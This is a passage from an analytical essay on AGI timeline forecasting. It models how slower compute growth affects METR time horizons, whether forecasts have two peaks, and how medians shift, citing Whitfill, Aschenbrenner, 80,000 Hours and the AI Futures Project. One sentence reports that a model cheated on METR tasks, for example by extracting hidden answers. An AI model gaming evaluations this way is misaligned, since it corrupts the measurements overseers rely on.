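If E grows faster than this, algorithmic progress speeds up until it catches up, and if E grows more slowly, algorithmic progress slows. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that at current growth rates, half of the adjustment happens within months.

Now let ε be the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute, both grow at the same rate, and

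growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute.

Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so ε must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons.

In the model, algorithmic progress depends on compute, which was the crucial uncertainty in the worked path. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If physical compute then grew 1.5x a year after 2031, algorithms would improve 1.47x a year and effective compute would grow by 0.34 OOM a year. The 6 OOM gap would close in late 2036, almost four years later than without the slowdown.

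### The Llama and Qwen test

To check whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but not in algorithms. They used two open model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose developers had trained several sizes in nearly the same way. They measured the Llama horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

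On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose almost linearly with training compute over about four OOM. After allowing for the different levels of the two families and the benchmarks, a single slope for all of them accounted for 91% of the remaining variation. The largest models fell a little below the line, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%.

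The slope gives an ε of about 0.45, so each OOM of effective compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. On the worked path, the horizon would double every eight months until 2031 and every 3.3 years after that. The same slope implies algorithmic progress of about 3.5x a year, close to the usual estimate of 3x, though the 95% interval runs from about 2x to 37x.

Whitfill and colleagues don't consider a test on two model families decisive. The test also covers only half of their model. Because it holds algorithms fixed, it can show how the horizon depends on training compute, but not whether algorithmic progress slows when experimental compute does.

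### Month-long tasks in 2033

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute using OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by the news site *The Information*. They assumed that spending would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that FLOP per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. In their projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows.

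Models then reach a 50% horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029, a delay of four years. The delay is two years for a one-week horizon at the same reliability, and seven years for a one-month horizon at 80% reliability. As in the worked path, longer tasks and higher reliability mean a longer delay, because models reach those milestones later and more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

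These figures also show roughly how severe the slowdown is. A month of work is about four times as long as a week, and at 3.3x a year the horizon grows that much in 1.2 years. After the slowdown, the same growth takes two years longer, or about 3.2 years, so the horizon grows a little over a third as fast as before.

The results are based on the assumption that ε stays constant far beyond the range of the data. When Whitfill and colleagues let ε fall as compute rises, the curve fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, and the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. The downward bend in their data is slight and comes from only two model families, so that result deserves less weight than the main one. But it shows that diminishing returns and slower growth make each other worse.

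They also assume there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI improves algorithms fast enough to speed up its own development without more hardware. In their model, compute is the only input to algorithmic research, so extra researchers, human or AI, don't speed it up. They also tested adding human researchers, whose number at OpenAI had grown 1.6x a year. Halving compute growth then reduced the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. That test doesn't cover AI systems doing research, which could add labour much faster than hiring does.

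### Do the 2026 horizons fit?

Compute growth has not slowed yet, so nobody can test the predicted delay directly. But the assumption of proportional growth should also hold when horizons grow faster, and it has fit those periods poorly.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons with a larger set of tasks and still found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019. But *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an essay on the new data, puts the doubling time for models since 2024 at about 3.5 months, or growth of 10x a year, which is twice the old speed on a logarithmic scale. If λ/β and ε hadn't changed, compute growth would also have had to double on that scale, from 3–4x a year to 9–16x. Training compute grew only about 5x a year.

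The essay attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning. While reinforcement learning used only a small fraction of training compute, developers could scale it up much faster than their total compute, which made horizons grow faster. They can't keep scaling it that fast once it takes a large share, so the essay predicted a return to the seven-month trend in 2026 or 2027.

By November 2026 that slowdown hadn't appeared, even though reinforcement learning had come to use most of the training compute. That month METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *The Information* reported that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months (relayed in Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's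 Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours in August 2025. On the seven-month trend, a 40-hour horizon was due around October 2027, but it came about a year early. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a January 2026 forecast for the end of that year, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a month in mid-2027, before any of the slowdowns discussed here, and the four-year delay for month-long tasks disappears.

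AI-assisted research, the input that Whitfill and colleagues left out, is another possible cause of the speed-up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR studied Anthropic's research in 2026 and estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and it attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI.

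Some of the recent growth in horizons may come from measurement error. In February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that it was difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability because it solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and it has since added longer ones. In June, METR found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting the hidden answer to a task.

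Smaller errors matter less when growth is this fast. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical correction in March that cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but at 10x a year that is little more than a month of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also shows that progress about doubled in speed in early 2024, so the acceleration probably isn't limited to METR's tasks.

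A benchmark horizon is still longer than the horizon for ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of three hours at most, less than a tenth of the benchmark figure.

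Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that forecasters should stop extrapolating METR's chart. He finds that at 80% reliability, the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations imply. But growth at 50% reliability doesn't look slow against the older trend of doubling every seven months. In March, agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. In October, seven months later, they succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, which are twice as long, so progress at least matched that trend.

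At one doubling every seven months, a three-hour horizon in October 2026 reaches one month in early 2030, almost three years later than on the benchmark. That date is close enough to when a slowdown might occur that a modest shortfall in growth could add several more years.

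## When does a slowdown give a forecast two peaks?

A slowdown in compute growth gives a forecast two peaks only under fairly narrow conditions. More often it gives one early peak and a long tail. Several writers have argued, usually on the basis of compute, that AGI will arrive either by about 2030 or much later. Taken literally, that is a bimodal forecast, with one peak around the end of this decade, another some decades later, and a dip between them.

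### This decade or much later

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in 2024, in an addendum to the *From GPT-4 to AGI* section of *Situational Awareness*. He had been sceptical of short timelines because putting so much probability on one decade seemed to assume that the present is special. He had thought that if nobody knows what AGI takes, a forecaster should spread the probability thinly over many decades. He changed his mind when he decided that the uncertainty should be over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of years.

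By his estimate, Moore's law at its best delivered 1 to 1.5 OOM a decade, whereas effective compute will grow by more than 10 OOM this decade. Suppose a forecaster spreads probability evenly over 20 OOM of possible requirements, starting from the 2020 level. Growth of 10 OOM gives the 2020s a 50% chance of reaching the requirement. If growth slows to a third of that speed in the 2030s, that decade gets 17%, and a decade at the pace of Moore's law gets 5% to 7.5%. The 2020s get the most probability only because compute crosses more of the range in those years.

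Aschenbrenner expects the slowdown because much of this decade's growth comes from one-time gains. Besides the limits on money and talent discussed earlier, he notes that chip makers have already switched to AI-specific designs and from 64-bit to 8-bit numbers, which leaves little more to gain from such changes. He concludes that people can reasonably disagree about the median date, but that their most likely single year should certainly fall late this decade or so.

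80,000 Hours makes a similar case in its October 2026 update. It argues that AGI is most likely to arrive while the compute and labour going into AI are growing fastest, and that both will probably run into limits between 2028 and 2032. If AI can't contribute to AI research by then, the yearly chance that it will become able to falls substantially. If compute and the research workforce both grow much more slowly, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven. That would be 2.5 to 3.5 times slower, reducing growth of 1.08 OOM a year to between 0.31 and 0.43 OOM a year.

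The update also gives rough probabilities for three scenarios, assuming no major pause in AI development:

| Scenario | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | AI with transformative effects arrives in the next few years |
| Medium | 30% | Progress starts to slow around 2029, but AI gets there before 2036 |
| Others, including long | 30% | In the long case, AI masters well-defined tasks but not messy long-term work, and the economy can't supply enough compute to get further soon |

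The author adds that these numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

The probabilities don't form even two peaks, although three named scenarios can look like three. If "fast" means by the end of 2029, the chance averages about 12% a year until then and 5% a year from 2030 to 2035. For the yearly chance to rise above 5% again, the remaining 30% would have to fall within less than six years, and nothing in the long scenario suggests that. A footnote says the chance is probably lower in the 2030s than in the next five years, and lower still in the 2040s.

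A yearly chance that falls after the slowdown does not by itself give a forecast two peaks. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote that AGI is "this decade or bust", but clarified in brackets that he meant a lower probability per year after this decade. He also called AGI timelines "very lognormal", and a lognormal distribution has a single peak with a long tail on the late side.

### When the chance rises again

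The probability per year is proportional to growth in OOM per year, so a sudden drop in growth from a to b immediately multiplies that probability by b/a, whatever the forecaster believes about the compute requirement.

What happens next does depend on those beliefs. With growth constant at b, the probability per year is b × f_R(c(t)), and its slope is

b² × f_R′(c(t)),

which has the same sign as the slope of the requirement distribution. The yearly chance therefore climbs again if compute is still moving towards the most likely requirement, and keeps falling if compute has already passed it. Let M be the most likely gap and L the growth in OOM before the slowdown. For a requirement distribution with one peak, an abrupt slowdown gives two peaks in the dates exactly when

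M > L.

The worked path rises by 1 OOM a year from the start of 2027 until the start of 2031 and by 0.2 OOM a year after that, so L is 4. The table gives the probability per year for two normal distributions of the gap, both with a standard deviation of 2 OOM.

| Start of | Growth since 2027 (OOM) | Mean gap of 6 | Mean gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3 | 6.5% | 19.9% |
| 2031, just before the slowdown | 4 | 12.1% | 17.6% |
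| 2031, just after | 4 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 2036 | 5 | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| 2041 | 6 | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| 2051 | 8 | 2.4% | 0.2% |

With a mean gap of 6, the chance climbs until the slowdown cuts it to a fifth, then climbs again to a low second peak in 2041. With a mean gap of 3, compute passes the most likely requirement at the start of 2030, and the slowdown only stretches what is left into a long tail. (About 7% of the second distribution lies below zero, at levels compute had already passed by 2027. Removing it would raise every figure in that column by about 7% of itself and wouldn't change the shape.)

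The tall early peak in the first case can make an early date look more likely than it is. The year before the slowdown is the most likely single year, but only 16% of the probability falls before 2031.

How visible the second peak is depends on the width of the requirement distribution. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the late peak is higher than the low point before it by a factor of

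exp((M − L)² / 2σ²).

With M − L = 2 and σ = 2, the factor is 1.65, which raises 2.4% to 4.0%. If the forecaster were less sure of the requirement, with σ = 4, the factor would be 1.13, and the second peak would be hard to see on a graph.

If the requirement distribution is symmetric, M > L means that more than half of the probability lies beyond the slowdown. A published forecast that AGI will more likely than not arrive before growth slows therefore can't have a second peak this way. A forecast that puts the chance at 40%, as in 80,000 Hours' fast scenario, can have one, but M is then only a quarter of a standard deviation beyond L, and the late peak is only 3% higher than the low point (for example, 2.06% against 2.00%). The footnote about the 2030s and 2040s is as one would expect from this.

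### How far growth has to fall

Aschenbrenner's claim about the most likely year also depends on M. The peak just before the slowdown is the higher one as long as a × f_R(L) is greater than b × f_R(M), which for a normal distribution means

M − L < σ × √(2 ln(a/b)).

When growth drops to a fifth, the right-hand side is 1.8 standard deviations, or 3.6 OOM in the worked example. If a forecaster's central requirement is further out than that, their most likely year is around 2049 or later. That forecaster would give AGI less than a 4% chance of arriving before 2031, so the claim holds for most people in the debate, but "certainly" is too strong.

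A mild slowdown lowers the yearly chance only briefly. If algorithmic progress kept its pace, growth would fall only to 0.65 OOM a year in 2031. With a mean gap of 6, the yearly chance would then drop from 12% to 8%, return above 12% within two years, and peak at 13% in early 2034. The distribution technically has two peaks, but they are three years apart and the later one is higher. For this forecaster, growth has to fall below about 60% of its old rate for the yearly chance to stay down. 80,000 Hours describes a slowdown of 2.5 to 3.5 times, which would be enough.

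"Yearly chance" can also mean the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before, which is how 80,000 Hours uses the term. That number behaves differently:

| Chance during the year, if AGI has not arrived | Mean gap of 6 | Mean gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 38% |
| 2031 | 3% | 11% |
| 2041 | 8% | 18% |

In both columns, the chance of AGI in a given year, if it hasn't already arrived, falls at the slowdown and then climbs, although only the first forecast has two peaks. The chance climbs because each year without AGI rules out more of the lower compute requirements. A forecaster who expects this chance to be higher in 2041 than in 2031 may therefore still have a forecast with a single peak.

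### An uncertain or gradual slowdown

The examples so far assume that the slowdown's date is known, which makes the dip sharper than it would be in a forecast that allows for uncertainty about the date. If the slowdown is equally likely to start in 2029, 2031 or 2033, and the mean gap is again 6, the forecast is the average of three curves. Just after the start of 2033, when growth has slowed on all three paths, the chance is about 2.7% a year. It then rises to a second peak of about 3.3% in 2041, an increase of only 0.6 percentage points over eight years.

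A gradual slowdown has a similar effect. When growth changes smoothly, the probability per year rises as long as

(M − c) / σ² > −c″ / (c′)²,

where c is the OOM of growth so far, c′ the current growth rate and c″ the rate at which growth itself changes. The left side measures how quickly compute is moving into more plausible requirements, and the right side how quickly growth is fading. A dip appears only if the right side is larger for a while and the left side is larger again later.

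If growth declines in a straight line from 1 to 0.2 OOM a year between 2031 and 2034, the growth rate falls by 0.27 OOM a year each year. At the start of 2031 the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.27, so the chance keeps rising, to 12.9% in mid-2031. It then falls to 3.97% at the start of 2034 and recovers to 3.99% a year later, which is too small a rise to call a second peak. The rise is small because compute gets most of the way to the most likely requirement while growth is still slowing. Combining the gradual decline with the three possible starting dates removes even this small rise and leaves a single peak in 2032.

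A gradual decline is also more realistic. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that if AI companies stopped expanding their compute and staff today, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half.

### Are present methods enough?

Everything above assumes that enough effective compute produces AGI. Many people who expect AGI late doubt this assumption, and their doubt can give a forecast two peaks even without a slowdown.

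*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* holds that AGI requires a number of significant ideas about intelligence, comparable to gradient descent or universal computation. Many of these have to come in sequence, because one builds on another. The essay quotes an earlier version of the OOM argument from the researcher Carl Shulman, who said in an interview that the chance of AI per year is elevated because developers are running through so much of the range of possible inputs. The essay replies that this is valid only if all the necessary inputs are growing. The number of people doing deep original work on intelligence has grown far less than compute, and adding more people hardly speeds up ideas that have to come one after another.

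The case for "this decade or much later" depends on whether the missing ingredient is compute or ideas. Aschenbrenner spread his uncertainty over orders of magnitude (OOMs) instead of years, which is right if more compute is what is needed. If a chain of ideas is needed instead, counting OOMs doesn't help much in predicting when they will come, and it makes sense to spread the probability over years again.

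The essay suggests modelling the wait with Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes how long it takes for k events to happen one after another when each comes at an average rate of λ a year. Its density after t years is

λ^k × t^(k−1) × e^(−λt) / (k − 1)!,

and its peak is at (k − 1)/λ years. If AGI needs four more ideas and each takes ten years on average, the mean wait is 40 years and the most likely wait is 30.

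Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that present methods suffice and a 50% chance that AGI needs those four ideas, counting from 2027. If present methods suffice, the mean gap is 3 OOM, as in the one-peak case above. The overall forecast is a mixture, the weighted average of the two date distributions.

| | Compute keeps growing 1 OOM a year | Growth drops to 0.2 in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Early peak | 10% a year (2030) | 10% a year (2030) |
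| Low point | 0.3% (late 2036) | 1.12% (2047) |
| Late peak | 1.1% (2057) | 1.14% (mid-2050s) |

The two peaks are clearest when compute never slows. Contrary to what people usually expect, the slowdown almost erases the second peak, because it spreads the later "present methods suffice" dates over the years that would otherwise have been the dip between the peaks.

A mixture of two normal distributions with equal weights and equal standard deviations has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Dwarkesh Patel doubts that current models can become good employees, because they don't learn on the job as people do, but he gives even odds that AI will learn that way by 2032. He says his distributions are wide, so that date is too close to the compute-based dates to produce a separate peak.

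The two causes can also be linked. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, considers the "bust" half of Aschenbrenner's argument. He argues that if clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion don't produce AGI, further scaling is unlikely to be worth the money compared with hiring human researchers. AGI would then depend on new insights, which he thinks may well have to come from studying the brain. On that view, ideas replace compute as the main source of progress at the slowdown, so the dates after it should depend on the pace of research rather than the slower growth of compute.

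### Telling the two causes apart

The simplest test is to ask the forecaster what they would expect if compute kept growing at today's rate. A second peak caused by the slowdown would disappear, because steady growth turns one peak in the requirement into one peak in the dates, while a second peak caused by a mixture would remain and might become clearer.

Changing the slow growth rate can also move the late peak. In the two-peak case with a mean gap of 6, doubling growth after 2031 from 0.2 to 0.4 OOM a year moves the late peak from 2041 to 2036 and doubles its height to 8%. In the mixture, the peak in the 2050s comes from the ideas component, so faster chips hardly move it.

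Forecasters should also react differently to the same news depending on the cause. Suppose AGI has not arrived by the start of 2031. A forecaster with only the compute argument rules out the compute requirements already reached and otherwise believes what they did before. A forecaster with the mixture must also change the weights. They had given AGI roughly a 70% chance of arriving before 2031 if present methods suffice and almost no chance otherwise, so their 50% probability that present methods suffice should fall to about a quarter.

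(A requirement distribution can itself have two peaks, for instance if AGI takes either a little more compute than today or about as much as evolution used. This is a mixture over requirements, and the dates would show two peaks even on a steady path. Unlike a peak that depends on ideas, though, the late one would move when compute growth changed.)

### Do published forecasts have two peaks?

Few forecasters publish a full curve, but the chances they give for particular years are enough for a rough check. Dividing the probability between two dates by the number of years gives these averages for three forecasts discussed earlier:

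| Forecast | Per year until 2030 | 2030 to 2050 | 2050 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's interactive model (2023) | 8% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Cotra (2020) | 0.8% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Cotra's model with the XPT superforecasters' inputs (2022) | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

None of them falls and then rises again, although averages over twenty or fifty years could hide a small dip.

Epoch AI's model gives the clearest single peak, with a high chance before 2030 and a thin tail. Barnett's requirement distribution would also give one peak on the worked path, because compute would pass his central requirement in 2029, before the slowdown.

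Cotra's forecast meets the condition for two peaks. Her slowdown comes in the early 2040s, when effective compute has reached about 10^33 FLOP, below her median requirement of 10^34.4. But her distribution is very wide. If its standard deviation is around 4 OOM, the late peak would be only about 5% higher than the low point between the peaks, and since her spending curve bends gradually, even this small rise probably disappears.

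*Views on when AGI comes* has a late hump but no early peak. It gives AGI a 3% to 10% chance in the next 10 to 15 years and 40% to 45% in the 45 years after that, with a median around 2075. The yearly average is therefore between 0.2% and 1% at first and just under 1% later. Its author describes the numbers as little more than guesses, and sets a high bar for AGI, defining it as something that can work things out for itself and so affect the world as much as humanity does.

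At the other extreme, according to *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, the researcher Abram Demski gives about a 50% chance of fast, recursively self-improving general intelligence by 2029. A reader who gives the two views equal weight gets a combined forecast with a high early peak. If much of Demski's other 50% falls in the 2030s and 2040s, it fills the dip after that peak, and the forecast has no second one.

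## Why can a small disagreement about requirements move the median by decades?

Debates about timelines tend to compare median dates because most forecasters publish little else. A median depends heavily on how fast compute is growing around that date. If growth is slow by then, two people who nearly agree about the requirement can have medians many years apart. Their medians can be decades apart only if they disagree by several orders of magnitude or expect growth almost to stop.

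### Growth at the median date

If a forecaster raises the median requirement by Δ OOM, compute has to grow by another Δ OOM to reach it. Therefore

shift in the median date ≈ Δ × (years per OOM at the median date).

The rule is exact if the growth rate is constant between the old median and the new one. Today's growth rate matters only if it lasts until then. If the rate is falling over that period, the real shift is larger than the rule gives.

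The table compares three forecasters who differ only in their median gap. All three accept the worked path, on which growth drops from 1 OOM a year to 0.2 at the start of 2031, and each has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 OOM.

| Median gap at the start of 2027 (OOM) | Median date | Chance before 2031 | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2030 | 69% | mid-2027 | late 2038 |
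| 4 | 2031 | 50% | mid-2028 | late 2043 |
| 5 | 2036 | 31% | mid-2029 | late 2048 |

Raising the median estimate of the compute gap from 3 to 4 OOM delays the median arrival date by one year, from 2030 to 2031, while raising it from 4 to 5 OOM delays it by five years. Yet each increase lowers the chance of arrival before 2031 by 19 percentage points. Comparing only the median dates therefore makes the second disagreement look five times as serious as the first. It also hides part of the first disagreement, because the 90th percentiles of those two forecasts are five years apart.

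The same effect can make a forecaster less certain after seeing evidence against short timelines. A reader asked the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, whether another year of data would narrow its forecast. The group replied that it probably would, but that evidence for longer timelines might widen the forecast, partly because compute and labour grow more slowly further in the future.

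### How large a disagreement takes two decades?

This table shows how many OOM it takes to move a median by 20 years if growth stays constant over that time.

| Growth in effective compute at the median date | Years per OOM | OOM needed for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 12x a year (recent trend) | 0.93 | 22 |
| 4.5x (physical compute 1.5x, algorithms 3x) | 1.5 | 13 |
| 2.2x (physical compute 1.5x, algorithms slowing with it) | 2.9 | 7 |
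| 1.6x (the worked path after 2031) | 5 | 4 |
| 1.3x | 8.8 | 2.3 |
| 1.03x (only GDP growth, after Cotra's other ceilings) | 78 | 0.26 |

Four OOM is a factor of 10,000. That would be a large error in an engineering estimate, but it is modest in this debate, where Barnett's standard deviation was 3 OOM and Crox cut Davidson's requirement by 3.7 OOM in one revision.

A modest disagreement can move the median by decades, but only if the medians fall after the slowdown and algorithmic progress has nearly stopped. Cotra's 2020 inputs come close to this. In the hand calculation for her medium-horizon hypothesis, the original date is 2048, and adding 3 OOM to the requirement delays it by about 18 years. The delay would be 13 years if growth continued at its 2048 rate, but algorithmic progress reaches its ceiling before the new date.

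For forecasters whose medians fall around 2030, a small disagreement about requirements moves the median by years rather than decades. If compute is still growing quickly, each extra OOM of required compute delays the median by about a year. If one median falls before the slowdown and the other after it, the average delay per OOM is between that and the longer delay that applies after the slowdown. On the worked path, gaps of 3 and 5 OOM give medians six years apart.

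In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), compute growth slows a great deal, but the forecast date is not very sensitive to the compute requirement. Physical compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then 2x in 2030, falling steadily to 1.25x by 2058. If only physical compute mattered, a disagreement of one OOM would move the date by 2.4 years at first and by more than ten years by the end. But software improves quickly throughout, so the actual effect is much smaller. Going from automating half of AI research and development to automating 99% of it takes between 3.0 and 8.4 OOM of effective compute, depending on one uncertain parameter. The median date stays before 2036 unless that requirement exceeds about 7.2 OOM.

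METR points out that a single parameter in the AI Futures Project's model could move its forecast of when AI will automate coding from 2028 to 2049. The parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last.

A small change in this parameter can greatly change the requirement. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project assumed that full coding automation needed a time horizon of three years, while his colleague Eli Lifland assumed about 125 years. If every OOM multiplies the horizon by 2.8, as Whitfill and colleagues estimated, those thresholds are 3.6 OOM apart. On the slow part of the worked path, that gap takes 18 years to cover. If each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, the thresholds are much closer together in compute. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that, with Kokotajlo's lower threshold and his other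 inputs, switching to doublings of constant difficulty delayed the date by only five years.

### Moving ten points of probability

Forecasters can also disagree without shifting the whole requirement distribution. Someone might start to doubt that present methods are enough, for example, and move 10 percentage points of probability from the years before the median to the distant future. The new median is then the old 60th percentile. If the density is roughly constant between the two,

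shift in the median date ≈ probability moved / density at the median.

Moving 10 percentage points of probability past the median delays it by 2.5 years if the density there is 4% a year, and by 10 years if the density is 1% a year.

In the earlier table, the forecaster with a median gap of 5 OOM has a density of 4% a year at the median. If compute had kept growing by 1 OOM a year, the density would have been 20%, and the same 10 points would have moved the median by only six months. Hadshar's forecast, which uses the XPT superforecasters' inputs, has an average density of 0.8% a year between 2050 and 2100, so 10 points would move its median of about 2090 by roughly 12 years.

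The two rules are consistent. Raising every requirement by a small amount Δ pushes about f_R × Δ of the probability past the old median date. The density of dates there is f_R × c′, and dividing the probability moved by this density gives the shift in the median, Δ / c′, which is the first rule. If a forecaster is less sure of the requirement, f_R is lower, so moving 10 points of probability shifts the median further, but the first rule doesn't depend on that uncertainty.

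Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder is an example with a long tail. He defined the milestone as an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it. He put the 10th percentile at 2027.5, the median at 2032.5 and the 90th percentile at 2085. The probability density therefore averages 8% a year between the first two dates and less than 0.8% a year between the last two.

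Those three numbers don't determine the density at the median, so estimating it requires assuming a curve. A lognormal curve through the median and the 90th percentile, with time measured from the end of 2025, gives a density of 3.6% a year at the median.

| Probability moved from early to late | New median | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | start of 2036 | 3.5 |
| 20 points | start of 2042 | 9.5 |
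| 30 points | late 2053 | 21 |

The second rule gives 2.8 years for the first row, which is too low because the density falls after the median. Delaying the median by two decades takes a disagreement of 30 points, which isn't small.

Lifland had already made a similar adjustment. His model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. When he allowed for mistakes in the model and shortages of data, the median moved by about a year and a half and the 90th percentile by 23 years.

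### What changed in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved both authors' medians for the Automated Coder earlier. Kokotajlo's went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went to mid-2030. (The update gives Lifland's previous median as early 2032, slightly earlier than the figure in the December post.)

Most of the change came from faster measured progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

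That threefold cut is 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, it saves about six months, or less if doublings are getting easier, so it explains at most about a third of his shift. If the horizon doubled only every 3.3 years, as it would on the worked path after 2031, the same cut would save more than five years.

In August the project added two other methods of setting the requirement, one that extrapolates AI companies' revenue and one that extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and the AI Futures Project said its timelines had shortened slightly.

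When growth is fast, the requirement matters little, as the simplest version of the uplift method shows. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20x. Going from a gain of 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the requirement to 32x, the median in the project's full model, adds only three and a half months.

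The agreement between the three methods is some evidence about the requirement but none about the compute path, because all three use the same path. Brendan Halstead, the update's third author, noted that the project had not revised its compute and labour projections since December, and that he now expected more investment than they assumed.

The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the chances to 60% and 80%. His forecast rises by an average of 4 percentage points a year between those dates, so it reaches 70% around mid-2032. Taking off ten points therefore delayed the 70th percentile by about 2.5 years, as the second rule predicts.

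Kokotajlo's distribution is much more concentrated. The uplift method has about half the weight in his forecast. According to figures that a reader of the August update quoted from the AI Futures Project's forecast site, this method gives the Automated Coder a 10th percentile of November 2026, a median of October 2027 and a 90th percentile of May 2031. Even at the average density between that median and the 90th percentile, about 11 percentage points a year, moving 10 points of probability would delay the median by less than a year.

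The August dates aren't fully comparable with the earlier ones, because the authors now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier, they had not been clear about whether they were allowing for things like government intervention.

### What to report with the median

Confusing different summary numbers can make a forecaster seem to change their mind more than they have. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year, 2027, with a new date that came from setting every input to its median. The default version of that date also used Lifland's inputs, though some articles presented it as Kokotajlo's view. Measured by the median both times, Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI (here, AI at least as good as top experts at virtually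 all cognitive tasks) had moved from 2028, as of April 2025, to December 2030.

When several inputs are uncertain, the date with every input at its median can also be well away from the median date.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that no single number can summarise such forecasts. Ord uses an earlier version of Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at the level of top experts. The most likely year was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord also divides the probability by US presidential term:

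| Period | Chance |
|---|---|
| Current term | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Someone planning only for the most likely term would be ignoring almost two-thirds of the probability.

The probability of reaching the milestone by fixed years is also the best way to compare forecasters who agree about compute growth. It shows how much probability each forecaster puts on the requirements that compute will have reached by then, and slow growth can't exaggerate the difference as it can with medians. One year isn't enough, because people who disagree about 2030 may agree about 2050. Probabilities for 2030, 2035, 2050 and 2100 would cover most disputes, and the last would also show how likely the forecaster thinks it is that the milestone won't arrive this century.

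Percentiles are more useful for planning because they show how long a project might have to wait. Forecasters usually give the 10th, 50th and 90th, but the 25th and 75th would help a great deal when a forecast is skewed. A 60th or 75th percentile from Lifland would have removed most of the guesswork about the density near his median.

To show why they expect a late date, forecasters need to report the requirement and the compute path separately, along with the base year for algorithms and the exact milestone. For example, "a median gap of 5 OOM at the start of 2027, with a standard deviation of 2, and growth of 1 OOM a year until 2031 and 0.2 after that" is enough to recalculate every number in the third row of the first table. If chip production then grows faster than expected, a reader can update the path without changing the requirement.

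Ord rightly notes that forecasters with very different medians often have distributions that overlap a lot, so they may disagree less than they think. But overlapping distributions can also hide a disagreement. Someone who expects a low requirement and slow growth may have almost the same distribution as someone who expects a high requirement and fast growth, yet they should react in opposite ways to news about chip factories.

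### Swapping one input at a time

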